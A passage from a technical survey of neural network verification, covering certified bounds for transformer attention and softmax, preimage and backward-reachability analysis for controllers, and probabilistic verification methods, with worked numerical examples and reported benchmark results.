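The radius that interval bounds can certify shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each extra layer. Linear bounds do far better, but on Yelp their certified radius still shrinks by a factor of two to three per layer. The last column may exaggerate the remaining gap because it considers only real words. A point between words might change the prediction at a shorter distance.

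### Zonotopes with a norm, and convex softmax bounds

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes instead of linear bounds. An ordinary zonotope has to enclose a Euclidean ball in a larger shape with flat faces. DeepT's multi-norm zonotope has a second group of symbols, φ, that share one norm limit:

x = c + a·φ + b·ε, with ‖φ‖_p ≤ 1 and every ε_i in [−1, 1]

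The value ranges over c ± (‖a‖_q + ‖b‖₁), where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm from the section on back-substitution. The φ symbols describe the original perturbation exactly, and each approximation adds ordinary ε symbols. On the two-neuron example network with the unit disc as input, the usual ReLU rule gives y = x₁ + 0.71 + 0.35ε₃ + 0.35ε₄, so y ≤ 2.41. A zonotope that starts from the box around the disc gives the looser bound y ≤ 3.

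To multiply two such formulas, a verifier expands the product, keeps the linear terms, and encloses the products of symbols in an interval. This can preserve relations that McCormick bounds ignore. For example, if x = ε, then x·x = ε², which lies in [0, 1].

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, bound each softmax weight as a single function of all the scores. The lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds concave. In the example with two scores, let t = s₂ − s₁, which lies in [−1, 1]. The chord gives e^t ≤ 1.54 + 1.18t, and therefore

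a₁ ≥ 1/(2.54 + 1.18t)

The right side is convex in t, so any tangent to it is a valid linear lower bound for back-substitution.

### The exact minimum of a weighted softmax

To bound a margin, a verifier needs a lower bound on the sum Σ_j c_j a_j, where a_j is the softmax weight on token j and c_j is a lower bound on how much that token's value contributes to the margin per unit of weight. It doesn't need separate bounds on the weights. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to minimize this sum exactly when each score has its own interval.

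The sum is a weighted average of the coefficients c_j. Raising one score pulls the average towards that token's coefficient, so the average either rises or falls throughout that score's interval. Some minimum therefore has every score at an end of its interval. At that minimum, tokens whose coefficients are below the average have their highest scores, and tokens whose coefficients are above it have their lowest. For K tokens, we can therefore sort the coefficients from smallest to largest, set the first m scores to their highest values and the rest to their lowest for each m from 0 to K, and take the smallest result. This requires checking K + 1 combinations instead of 2^K.

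With coefficients 0, 1 and 2 and all scores in [0, 1], the four candidates are:

| Scores raised to 1 | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 |
| First | (0 + 1 + 2)/(e + 2) = 0.636 |
| First two | (0 + e + 2)/(2e + 1) = 0.733 |
| All three | 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.636. Bounding the three weights separately gives each the interval [0.155, 0.576] and yields a lower bound of 0.466. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 raises the bound to 0.579.

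No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score intervals can return more than this minimum, because scores inside the intervals attain it. Sorting takes most of the time, so the number of operations grows as K log K.

Vertex-CROWN gets the intervals and coefficients from CROWN and then solves each softmax exactly. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested it on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, using a single attention layer and 16 patches per image. At ε = 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3% of correctly classified images and Vertex-CROWN certified 77.8%. With 49 patches, CROWN certified 46.5% and Vertex-CROWN 92.5%. Both certified far fewer images when the classifier had to distinguish all ten digits. Even at ε = 0.02, CROWN certified only 3.3% and Vertex-CROWN 12.9%.

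Gains were also smaller when feedforward layers followed the attention. On Fashion-MNIST models with 71% accuracy, taking the better of the two bounds for each rival class raised verified accuracy at ε = 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%. On a similar MNIST model, computing both bounds took about ten times as long as CROWN alone. Almost all of the extra time was spent computing the intervals and coefficients rather than sorting.

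α-CROWN, which optimizes its slopes, sometimes certifies more images than Vertex-CROWN. On a model with several heads and a connection that skips the attention layer, α-CROWN certified 41.0% of images at ε = 0.03, compared with 33.7% for Vertex-CROWN. But at ε = 0.05, α-CROWN certified 6.7% and Vertex-CROWN 16.3%.

### Choosing planes for the products

Vertex-CROWN takes the score intervals as given, but those intervals depend on how well the verifier bounds the products of queries and keys. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds on these products. Each product has two upper McCormick planes, U₁ and U₂, and the original method always used U₁. The smaller of the two is

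min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line, α(U₁ − U₂), gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. The lower planes work the same way. GenBaB uses the same weighted average for products, but writing it with a ReLU lets a verifier reuse methods for choosing ReLU slopes.

Liu and colleagues tried two such methods. The fast one uses DeepPoly's area rule to choose α = 0 or α = 1. But if the ranges come only from the intervals of the two factors, the range of U₁ − U₂ is exactly symmetric about zero, so the areas are always equal and the rule gives no reason to prefer either plane. The slower method optimizes every α for the final margin, as α-CROWN does.

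The experiments covered sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. One word's vector could change within an ℓ1 ball, which limits the total change across its coordinates. The new methods certified about the same radii as the original method on one-layer models. On six-layer models, optimizing α certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the original method did, and the area rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large. Finding the largest certified radius on the six-layer SST model took an average of 11 seconds with the original method, 13 with the area rule and 974 when optimizing α.

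### A varying query makes the problem hard

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, asks which part of a single head makes exact certification difficult. Let h_j be token j's value measured along some direction of interest. The head's output along that direction exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ_j e^(s_j) (h_j − λ) > 0

If the token that supplies the query is fixed, the j-th term depends only on token j. When the tokens vary independently, a program can maximize each term separately and search for the λ at which the maxima sum to zero. That λ is the exact worst case, and for boxes and ellipsoids it can be computed in polynomial time. This method remains exact when a token's score and value change together, which Vertex-Softmax cannot take into account.

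When the query varies too, certification over boxes is NP-hard even with two tokens. The proof fixes the values and makes the output increase with the score between the two tokens. This score multiplies one token's coordinates by the other's, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the boxes, where every coordinate is at its lower or upper bound. Finding that corner can encode the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The difficulty therefore comes from the product of query and key rather than from the softmax.

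Approximation is also hard. Suppose the score between the two tokens can vary by between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can bound every such head's output to within 1/200 of its range. These proofs require the tokens to lie in boxes. With fixed values and two tokens in balls centred at zero, the largest score is easy to compute from a spectral norm. The complexity for balls in general remains open.

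### Certificates for GPT-2's heads

When the query varies, Ataei relaxes the whole head with a moment matrix like the one in the section on semidefinite programs. The matrix includes products of attention weights and token changes, so the relaxation accounts for how they vary together. For the softmax, let t_j be the logarithm of the weight a_j. The condition a_j ≥ e^(t_j) is convex, so the relaxation keeps it exactly, and a chord of the exponential over t_j's interval bounds a_j from above. The chord's error shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so halving the perturbation radius divides the total error by about four.

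Bounds that use only separate ranges for scores and values cannot match this. If a token's score rises as its value falls, interval methods still pair its highest score with its highest value, a combination that no input produces. Halving the input radius then only halves the error.

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. Each head read five tokens, and each token's normalized vector could move within a ball. The table gives the median error of each upper bound as a percentage of the output's range. The interval-based bound uses only separate ranges for scores and values. When the query varies, the true maximum is unknown, so the error is measured against the largest output found by a search.

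| Query | Radius, as share of vector length | CROWN | α-CROWN | Interval-based bound | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter than both linear methods in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. It took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one, while CROWN took 0.02 seconds or less. The interval-based bound was worse than CROWN at small radii and better at the largest ones. Vertex-CROWN similarly helped more at the larger radius on Fashion-MNIST, adding less than 3 percentage points at ε = 0.01 but more than 8 at ε = 0.02.

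Even these small radii allow large changes in attention. At a radius of 1%, the upper bound on a head's least certain attention weight was typically about 14 times the lower bound.

Numerical solvers can also make such a certificate unsound. In 230 of 60,154 cases in an early run on artificial heads, the solver's answer was lower than an output that some input actually produced. Ataei therefore uses the solver's multipliers to compute a separate bound, with an allowance for rounding, that is valid even if the solver has not converged.

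### Separate worst cases add up

CROWN bounds one operation at a time, and each operation may have its worst case at a different input. On the unit disc, x₁² and x₂² can each reach 1, so bounding them separately gives x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2, although the sum never exceeds 1.

The variance in layer normalization is a sum of this kind. For a vector of d entries that moves within a ball of radius ρ, the squared changes contribute at most ρ²/d to the variance. Bounding each entry's square separately gives a bound of (d − 1)ρ²/d, which is 767 times as large for GPT-2 small, where d = 768. This may help explain why removing the division by the standard deviation made the earlier certificates tighter.

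Ataei proves that this excess affects every method that bounds operations separately, and that for a single layer of operations no choice of slopes removes it. The result concerns only the curved part of a function, which remains after subtracting its linear approximation at the original input. For GPT-2 blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a feedforward network, the theory predicts that bounds on this part are too large by a median factor of 140. At the smaller radii tested, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times the predicted size. Tightening the softmax bounds alone would leave most of the excess, because the feedforward activations and the products of attention weights and values account for 79% to 92% of the predicted total.

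### Whole models and single heads

A certificate for one head does not prove that the model's answer stays the same, because later layers can amplify a small change in the head's output. The next table separates the two kinds of result.

| Work | What the certificate covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2020 | Whole sentiment classifier | Up to 3 layers, 4 heads per layer |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Whole sentiment classifier | Up to 6 layers, 8 heads per layer; TinyBERT with 4 layers, 12 heads per layer |
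| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026 | Whole image classifier | One attention block, up to 49 patches |
| Ataei, 2026 | Single heads, one at a time | All 144 heads of GPT-2 small |

The whole-model results also depend on simplifications. The standard models of Liu and colleagues, like the earlier ones, omit the division by the standard deviation in layer normalization, and the image classifiers have no layer normalization at all. In the language experiments, only one or two words could change. Liu and colleagues also point out that a ball around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words. A proof for such a ball may therefore cover few synonyms, which can be further away.

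### Claims about a model's internals

Interpretability researchers often make claims about what one attention head does, such as that it favours one answer over another. They usually test these claims on a sample of inputs. A single-head certificate can prove some of them for every input in a set.

The claim must first be expressed as a direction along which to measure the head's output. Ataei suggests either a direction used to detect or steer a concept, or the difference between the output weights of two possible next tokens. In the second case, the measured value is the head's direct contribution to the margin between those tokens, if the scale of the final layer normalization is held fixed. A positive certified lower bound then proves that the head directly increases the first token's margin over the second for every input in the set. The proof does not cover the head's indirect effects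 through later layers.

The same calculation applies to edits that change only a head's value and output matrices, since these leave the attention weights a_j unchanged for given inputs to the head. The edit changes the head's output by Σ_j a_j(N′ − N)z_j, where z_j is token j's vector and N and N′ are the combined value and output matrices before and after the edit. This sum has the same form as a single head's output, so the same certificate can bound the edit's direct effect. Deleting the head is the case N′ = 0. Edits to the queries or keys change the attention weights, so they do not fit this form.

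Certified radii can also suggest which words matter to a prediction, since a smaller radius may mean that the model is more sensitive to that word. Shi and colleagues tested this on 100 film reviews, using human sentiment labels that score each word from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly positive or negative). The words with the smallest certified radii, relative to the length of their vectors, had an average score of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the words ranked most important by gradients. The words ranked least important averaged 0.01 using certified radii and 0.40 using gradients. These rankings don't prove which words matter, because a small certified radius can also mean that the bound for that word is loose.

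## Bounding which inputs cause an outcome and how likely it is

The methods so far start from a set of inputs and bound the output. Some problems start from the output instead, such as finding which positions make a controller steer into a wall, or how often this will happen when sensor noise is random. Linear bounds help with both because they bound the output as a function of the inputs.

### Ruling inputs out and guaranteeing them

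The preimage of an output set Y is the set of inputs in X that the network maps into Y. In the two-neuron example network, y reaches 2 only when x₁ = 1, so the preimage of y ≥ 2 is one edge of the input square. Back-substitution gave the upper bound y ≤ x₁ + 2, so any input with y ≥ 2 must have x₁ ≥ 0. This rules out the left half of the square but leaves the whole right half.

A linear upper bound always gives an over-approximation, which contains the preimage. A linear lower bound gives an under-approximation, which lies inside the preimage. For example, the lower bound y ≥ 2x₁ guarantees y ≥ 1 wherever x₁ ≥ 1/2. That region has area 1, while the full preimage of y ≥ 1 has area 5/4.

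To prove that a robot cannot hit an obstacle, we need an over-approximation of the dangerous states. If it contains no starting state, every starting state is safe. To prove that the robot will reach its charging station, or that a network is right on at least 90% of inputs, we need an under-approximation of the states or inputs that succeed, because an over-approximation may include some that fail.

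In *The inverse problem for neural networks*, Forets and Schilling (2023) compute exact preimages for piecewise-linear networks by working backwards through the layers. For an affine layer, they substitute Wx + b into the constraints. For a ReLU layer, they treat each on/off pattern separately, which can produce exponentially many pieces. Many pieces are also unbounded, because ReLU maps every negative number to 0.

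The exact method can show how a small network behaves far from its training data. Forets and Schilling trained a network to approximate x²/20 for x between −20 and 20, then computed which inputs give outputs from 100 to 105. These inputs are [−80.9, −77.4] and [68.5, 71.5] for the network, whereas the true parabola reaches the same outputs at ±[44.7, 45.8].

Exact computation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) therefore uses approximate preimages to find unsafe regions while training a network that certifies safety.

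### Feeding the output constraint back

The region x₁ ≥ 0 is loose because its bound uses pre-activation ranges for the whole square, but inputs with y ≥ 2 have narrower ranges. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) presents INVPROP, which uses the output constraint to tighten the bounds on hidden layers.

In the example, restricting x₁ to [0, 1] narrows both pre-activation ranges from [−2, 2] to [−1, 2]. The upper edges of the triangles then give y ≤ (4x₁ + 4)/3, so y ≥ 2 requires x₁ ≥ 1/2. Each round halves the distance to the true lower bound on x₁, so the next two rounds give x₁ ≥ 3/4 and x₁ ≥ 7/8.

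INVPROP enforces the output constraint with a multiplier γ ≥ 0, much as β-CROWN enforces a split. For every input with y ≥ 2,

x₁ ≥ x₁ + γ(2 − y) ≥ x₁ + γ(2 − (x₁ + 2)) = (1 − γ)x₁

The minimum of the last expression over the square is a valid lower bound on x₁. With γ = 0 the bound is −1, which is only the edge of the square, and with γ = 1 it is 0. INVPROP tunes γ and the slopes together by gradient ascent. It can bound any linear function of the inputs this way, and each bound gives one flat side of a convex enclosure. Ordinary bound propagation is the special case γ = 0.

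The output constraint can tighten the bounds on any layer, so the bounds on early layers depend on those of later ones, and INVPROP has to pass over the network repeatedly. If it refines every layer, its running time grows with the square of the depth. Closely approximating a round shape in many dimensions also takes a very large number of flat sides, so Kotha and colleagues recommend boxes for high-dimensional inputs.

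Even the tightest convex enclosure fits badly when the preimage is not convex. Kotha and colleagues enclosed the inputs that a small two-input classifier treats as similar to its training data. A single enclosure had 4.4 times the volume of the true set. Splitting the input space into four quadrants reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds.

INVPROP can also speed up ordinary robustness proofs. As in the zonotope refinement described earlier, the verifier considers only inputs that could violate the property. In a test on an object detector with 8,112 inputs and 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN verified 48 of 116 harder instances, and using INVPROP on the last two hidden layers added six more.

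### Covering a preimage with many pieces

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) iteratively approximates the preimage from inside or outside with a union of non-overlapping polytopes (bounded shapes with flat sides).

1. Compute linear bounds on each piece of the input set, and tune their slopes to enlarge an under-approximation or shrink an over-approximation.
2. Use random samples to estimate which piece has the largest gap between the approximation and the true preimage.
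3. Split that piece, either on an input or on a neuron.

The best slopes for this purpose can differ from those α-CROWN chooses. In the example, slope 0 gives the higher minimum, but its bound, y ≥ 0, does not guarantee y ≥ 1 anywhere. Slope 1 guarantees y ≥ 1 on a quarter of the square.

On a parking task with two inputs, the exact preimage took an average of 53 minutes to compute and had 13 polytopes. PREMAP covered 94.5% of it with four polytopes in about a second. The next test used an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, and the polytopes had to cover at least 75% of the correctly classified images around one test image. When all 784 pixels could change by up to 0.07, PREMAP needed 40 polytopes and 29 seconds. At 0.09, it needed 563 polytopes and 366 seconds.

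Having fewer free inputs does not always make the problem easier. When the 16 pixels in a 4 × 4 patch at the centre of the image could take any value and the rest were fixed, 678 polytopes covered just 43% of the preimage. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large number of unstable neurons.

The samples only guide PREMAP's choices, so every polytope is sound even if the samples are misleading. The coverage percentages, however, are estimated from samples. In one MNIST test at ε = 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported 100% coverage after three seconds. The 100% figure doesn't prove robustness, because the samples may have missed a small uncovered region that contains a counterexample. A rigorous statement about the proportion of inputs needs exact volumes or an allowance for sampling error. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network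 Preimage Bounds* (2025) reports that checking coverage by sampling limits how far such methods scale.

On the parking task, INVPROP's over-approximations were slightly tighter and faster to compute than PREMAP's. On a larger controller with two layers of 256 neurons, PREMAP's over-approximation was an estimated 1.23 times the true volume after nine seconds, while INVPROP's was 1.88 times after six minutes. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's splitting with INVPROP's tighter hidden-layer bounds.

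### Working backwards from an obstacle

When a network controls a moving system, the next state depends on both the current state and the network's output. A forward analysis can fail if a robot might pass an obstacle on either side, because one convex shape around both paths also contains the obstacle. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) instead starts from the obstacle and finds the states that could lead to it.

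Suppose a robot at position x moves to x + u, where the network sets u = ReLU(x) − 1 and the motor limits u to [−1, 1]. An obstacle occupies the positions from 0 to 0.5. Working one step backwards from the obstacle has three parts.

1. Ignore the network and find every position from which some permitted move reaches the obstacle. These are the positions from −1 to 1.5.
2. Bound the network over this range with CROWN, which gives x − 1 ≤ u ≤ 0.6x − 0.4.
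3. Find every position from which some move between these bounds reaches the obstacle. This requires 2x − 1 ≤ 0.5 and 1.6x − 0.4 ≥ 0, so x lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

The positions that actually lead to the obstacle run from 0.5 to 0.75, so the result is a valid over-approximation. If the same interval were a goal, we would require every move between the bounds to reach it, which gives an under-approximation of 0.5 to 0.5625. The method does not require inverting the network. With several state variables, the first and third parts each require solving two linear programs per variable.

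To go back several steps, the basic algorithm uses each computed box as the next target, so the looseness of the boxes accumulates. A refined version, ReBReach-LP, also requires the states to pass through all the later boxes on their way to the obstacle. Rober and colleagues tested both on a double integrator, a model of an object moved by controlling its acceleration. The refinement reduced the excess area of the final box from 22 times the true area to 2.7 times, but increased the running time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds. In a separate test on a two-dimensional ground robot, the basic algorithm proved safety over nine steps in 2.35 seconds, where a forward analysis had failed.

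Kotha and colleagues write the controller and the equations of motion as one network, and join copies of it to cover several steps. INVPROP can then tighten the bounds for all the steps together. The table compares INVPROP with ReBReach-LP, which split its sets into smaller pieces in both tests.

| System | State variables | ReBReach-LP | INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, ten steps | 2 | 4,021 times the true volume, 43 s | 1.46 times the true volume, 18 s |
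| Quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) | 6 | Volume 0.064, 662 s | Volume 0.000025, 214 s |

The paper's text describes the quadrotor enclosure as 257 times smaller, but the volumes in its table imply a factor of about 2,600.

### From linear bounds to probabilities

Now suppose the inputs are random. In the example, 2x₁ ≥ 1 implies y ≥ 1, which in turn implies x₁ + 2 ≥ 1. The probabilities must follow the same order:

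P(2x₁ ≥ 1) ≤ P(y ≥ 1) ≤ P(x₁ + 2 ≥ 1)

If the inputs are uniform on the square, the bounds place the probability that y ≥ 1 between 1/4 and 1. The exact probability is 5/16. Splitting the square at x₁ = 0 tightens the upper bound. On the left half, y ≤ (2x₁ + 4)/3, so y ≥ 1 requires x₁ ≥ −1/2. This rules out a quarter of the square and narrows the interval to [1/4, 3/4].

PROVEN, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to general networks. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, describe it as the most scalable of the earlier analytical methods. It takes a linear lower bound a·x + b ≤ f(x) from back-substitution and computes the probability that a·x + b is positive. This is the probability of a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then

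P(f(x) > 0) ≥ Φ( (a·μ + b) / √(aᵀΣa) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as in GELU. The linear upper bound gives an upper limit in the same way. A Gaussian input can take any value, while linear bounds hold only on a bounded set, so a rigorous result must also allow for the small probability outside that set.

The implications behind these bounds do not depend on the input distribution, so for any distribution on the square, the probability that y ≥ 1 lies between P(x₁ ≥ 1/2) and P(x₁ ≥ −1/2). We can therefore reuse a preimage approximation when the distribution changes, but each numerical probability holds only for the distribution used to compute it.

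### Branch and bound for probabilities

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents PV, an algorithm that keeps a lower bound starting at 0 and an upper bound starting at 1.

1. Take the most probable undecided boxes and bound the output on each with CROWN.
2. If a box provably satisfies the property, add its probability to the lower bound.
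3. If a box provably violates the property, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Split the remaining boxes and repeat.

In the example, four equal strips along x₁ are enough to reach [1/4, 3/4] again. CROWN proves that y ≥ 1 everywhere in the strip from 1/2 to 1 and that y < 1 everywhere in the strip from −1 to −1/2. The half-space method needed only two pieces, but the probability of a box is much easier to compute. For independent inputs, it is the product of one probability per input. PV also handles discrete inputs, mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another. For correlated Gaussian inputs, it adds a linear layer that turns independent Gaussian variables into the correlated ones.

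PV can also verify fairness. Suppose a rule requires the approval rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for everyone else. If PV bounds the group's rate by [0.45, 0.47] and the rate for everyone else by [0.50, 0.52], the ratio is at least 0.45/0.52 ≈ 0.87, which proves that the rule is met. Boetius and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities if the boundary between satisfying and violating inputs has probability zero. Even then, PV may never decide a case where the ratio is exactly at the threshold. Their implementation does not account for rounding.

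The table shows results for the share of inputs that violate a safety property in one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The network's five input variables are uniformly distributed.

| Method | Time | Share of inputs in violation |
|---|---|---|
| PV | 10 seconds | 0.17% to 2.92% |
| PV | 1 minute | 0.61% to 2.26% |
| PV | 1 hour | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| ProVe_SLR, an exact method | 8 hours 46 minutes | 1.43% |
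| ε-ProVe, based on sampling | 65 seconds | At most 3.61%, with 99.9% confidence |

Running time depends heavily on the number of inputs. On a benchmark that predicts income from census data, PV solved problems with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes but timed out after an hour with eight. Enlarging the network, to as many as 10,000 neurons, made little difference. However, the larger networks did not predict income any better, so they may not have had more complicated decision boundaries. The fairness results depend on how accurately a Bayesian network fitted to the census data describes the population.

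In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to avoid unnecessary splits. They sample inputs whose outputs are near the boundary between safe and unsafe, fit a regression tree to the samples, and use the tree's boxes as the next pieces. CROWN still has to prove each box safe or unsafe, so unrepresentative samples can slow the search but can't make the result wrong. The method runs up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound. It assumes Gaussian inputs. Unlike ProbStar, an earlier method that follows each linear piece of the network, it isn't limited to ReLU networks.

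Splitting on neurons instead of inputs scales better for images, but it produces regions that are not boxes. Boetius and colleagues saw this as a promising direction but warned that such regions are expensive to integrate over. Wang and Tsiotras developed it later in 2025 as BaB-prob. In the example, splitting both neurons makes y linear in each case:

| Neurons on | Condition for y ≥ 1 | Probability of this case with y ≥ 1 |
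|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ ≥ 1 | 3/16 |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 1/16 |
| Second only | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | 1/16 |
| Neither | Impossible | 0 |

The total is exactly 5/16. In deeper layers, the boundary of a split is not a linear function of the inputs, so BaB-prob replaces it with linear bounds. It favours splits for which those bounds are likely to give the neuron the same sign.

Wang and Tsiotras prove the method complete for ReLU networks and report that it outperforms earlier methods on problems with a medium to large number of inputs, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Each case requires computing the probability that several linear conditions all hold. They suggest using numerical integration or random sampling for general distributions. Sampling adds error to the final interval, even though the linear bounds are sound.

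### Zonotopes with random symbols

A probabilistic zonotope gives a distribution to some of its noise symbols. The zonotope for the example was

y = x₁ + 1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2

If the inputs are uniform, we know the distribution of x₁. But ε₃ and ε₄ represent approximation errors, which depend on the inputs in a way the zonotope does not record, so a sound method must use their worst-case values. This gives P(y ≥ 2) ≤ P(x₁ ≥ 0) = 1/2, which is valid but loose, since the true probability is 0. Treating both errors as independent uniform variables would instead give P(y ≥ 1) = 1/2, when the true value is 5/16.

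A Dempster–Shafer structure can represent this kind of partial knowledge. It consists of several sets, each with a probability, and doesn't specify how that probability is spread within the set. After propagating every set through the network, we get a lower bound on the probability that the property holds by adding up the probabilities of the sets that certainly satisfy it, and an upper bound by including those that might. The four strips in the example, each with probability 1/4, again give [1/4, 3/4] with CROWN's bounds. This interval holds for any distribution that puts probability 1/4 in each strip, including non-uniform ones.

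Goubault and Putot (2024) combine these structures with zonotopes to verify ReLU networks whose input distributions are only partly known. This is useful when an engineer knows the range of a sensor error and roughly how often large errors occur, but not their exact distribution.

### Estimates that are not bounds

Another approach approximates the distribution at each layer with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, which is called moment matching. If a pre-activation is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after the ReLU is

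μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density. This formula is exact, and there is a similar one for the variance. The error comes from treating the ReLU's output as Gaussian again, although it is never negative and may equal zero with high probability.

Suppose the two inputs of the example network are independent standard normal variables. The exact mean and variance of y are then 1.13 and 1.36. A Gaussian with these values puts 17% of its probability below zero, although y is never negative. It also gives y ≥ 5 a probability of 0.05%, while the true value is 0.64%. It therefore underestimates, by a factor of about 14, the probability of the kind of rare event that a safety analysis might concern.

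Representing the inputs as a mixture of narrower Gaussians can reduce the error, because most components then lie almost entirely on one side of the ReLU's bend. The result is still an estimate unless a proof bounds the remaining error. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) proposes distributions and clusters as alternatives to an earlier grid-based domain and illustrates them on simple examples.

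Assuming that neurons are independent can also give wrong probabilities. Wang and Tsiotras point out that an earlier method makes this assumption at every layer. That method uses characteristic functions, which encode a distribution by its frequencies. If the inputs in the example are uniform, treating h₁ and h₂ as independent gives a 4% probability that y exceeds 2, even though y cannot exceed 2.

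Random testing avoids these assumptions and works for inputs of any dimension, but its conclusions hold only with a stated confidence. If 3,000 independent samples contain no violation, the violation probability is below 0.1% with about 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion samples.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which estimates the range of each hidden neuron from samples and uses these narrower ranges to build linear bounds. The method produced significantly tighter output bounds on competition problems that formal verifiers could not settle. But a sampled range may miss values the neuron can take, so the bounds hold only at the chosen confidence level, even when the property involves no randomness.

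## Finding out why a bound is loose

A few quick tests can often show whether an "unknown" result comes from a false property or a loose bound and, if the bound is the cause, which part of it to tighten.

### Measuring the gap

The first step is to run an attack, because tightening the bound cannot prove a false property. Back-substitution already provides a good starting point, the input where the final linear bound is worst. If the attack finds no counterexample, tightening can improve the certified bound by at most the distance between it and the best value the attack reached.

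The same comparison works for a whole test set. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained several CIFAR-10 networks from published settings, with ε = 2/255. On a network trained with MTL-IBP (described below), CROWN certified 50.1% of images, while 68.8% withstood an attack. Most of that gap was probably due to loose bounds, since a complete verifier had certified 63.2% on the original version of the network. On a network trained with plain IBP, the two figures were 53.2% and 57.5%, so a perfect verifier could certify at most 4.3 percentage points more.

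Running several verifiers on one network divides the gap further. Salman and colleagues did this for an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.05. Linear bounds with fixed slopes left 33.1% of images misclassified or uncertified, the best triangle relaxation left 23.3%, and mixed-integer programming left 11.4%. So poor slopes and loose pre-activation bounds accounted for 9.8 points, and the single-neuron barrier accounted for another 11.9. The remaining 11.4% consists of 6.1% for which the solver found counterexamples and 5.3% on which it ran out of time.

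Running IBP is also useful, because a linear bound that is looser than IBP's has badly chosen lines. Lyu and colleagues report an extreme case, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with IBP. IBP's lower bound on the margin averaged 2.13, while forward-mode linear bounds that used the area rule averaged about −246,000. With slope 0 for the lower line of every unstable neuron, the same linear method also averaged 2.13. They prove that CROWN with these lines is never looser than IBP. On a normally trained MNIST network, however, the area rule usually gave the tighter bounds, so slope 0 is not always the better choice.

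### Replacing one bound at a time

The larger example network from the section on back-substitution shows how to find which bound makes the result loose. Its second layer computes z₃ = h₁ + h₂ and z₄ = h₁ − h₂, its output is o = ReLU(z₃) + ReLU(z₄) + 1, and its true maximum is 5. A verifier that uses slope 1 for the lower lines in the first layer finds z₃ in [−2, 3], z₄ in [−3, 3] and o ≤ 6. The first layer's pre-activation bounds are already exact, so we test the second layer by substituting tighter ranges for one neuron at a time.

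| Change | Upper bound on o |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| z₃ in [0, 3] | 6 |
| z₄ in [−2, 2] | 5.5 |
| Both | 5.5 |
| Both, plus the joint constraint on h₁ and h₂ | 5 |

Half of the excess comes from the loose range for z₄. With exact ranges for z₃ and z₄, back-substitution would still give 5.5, so the other half comes from relaxing h₁ and h₂ separately. Either the joint constraint or splitting on z₂ removes that second half. The causes overlap, and the test shows only which changes are sufficient to tighten the bound.

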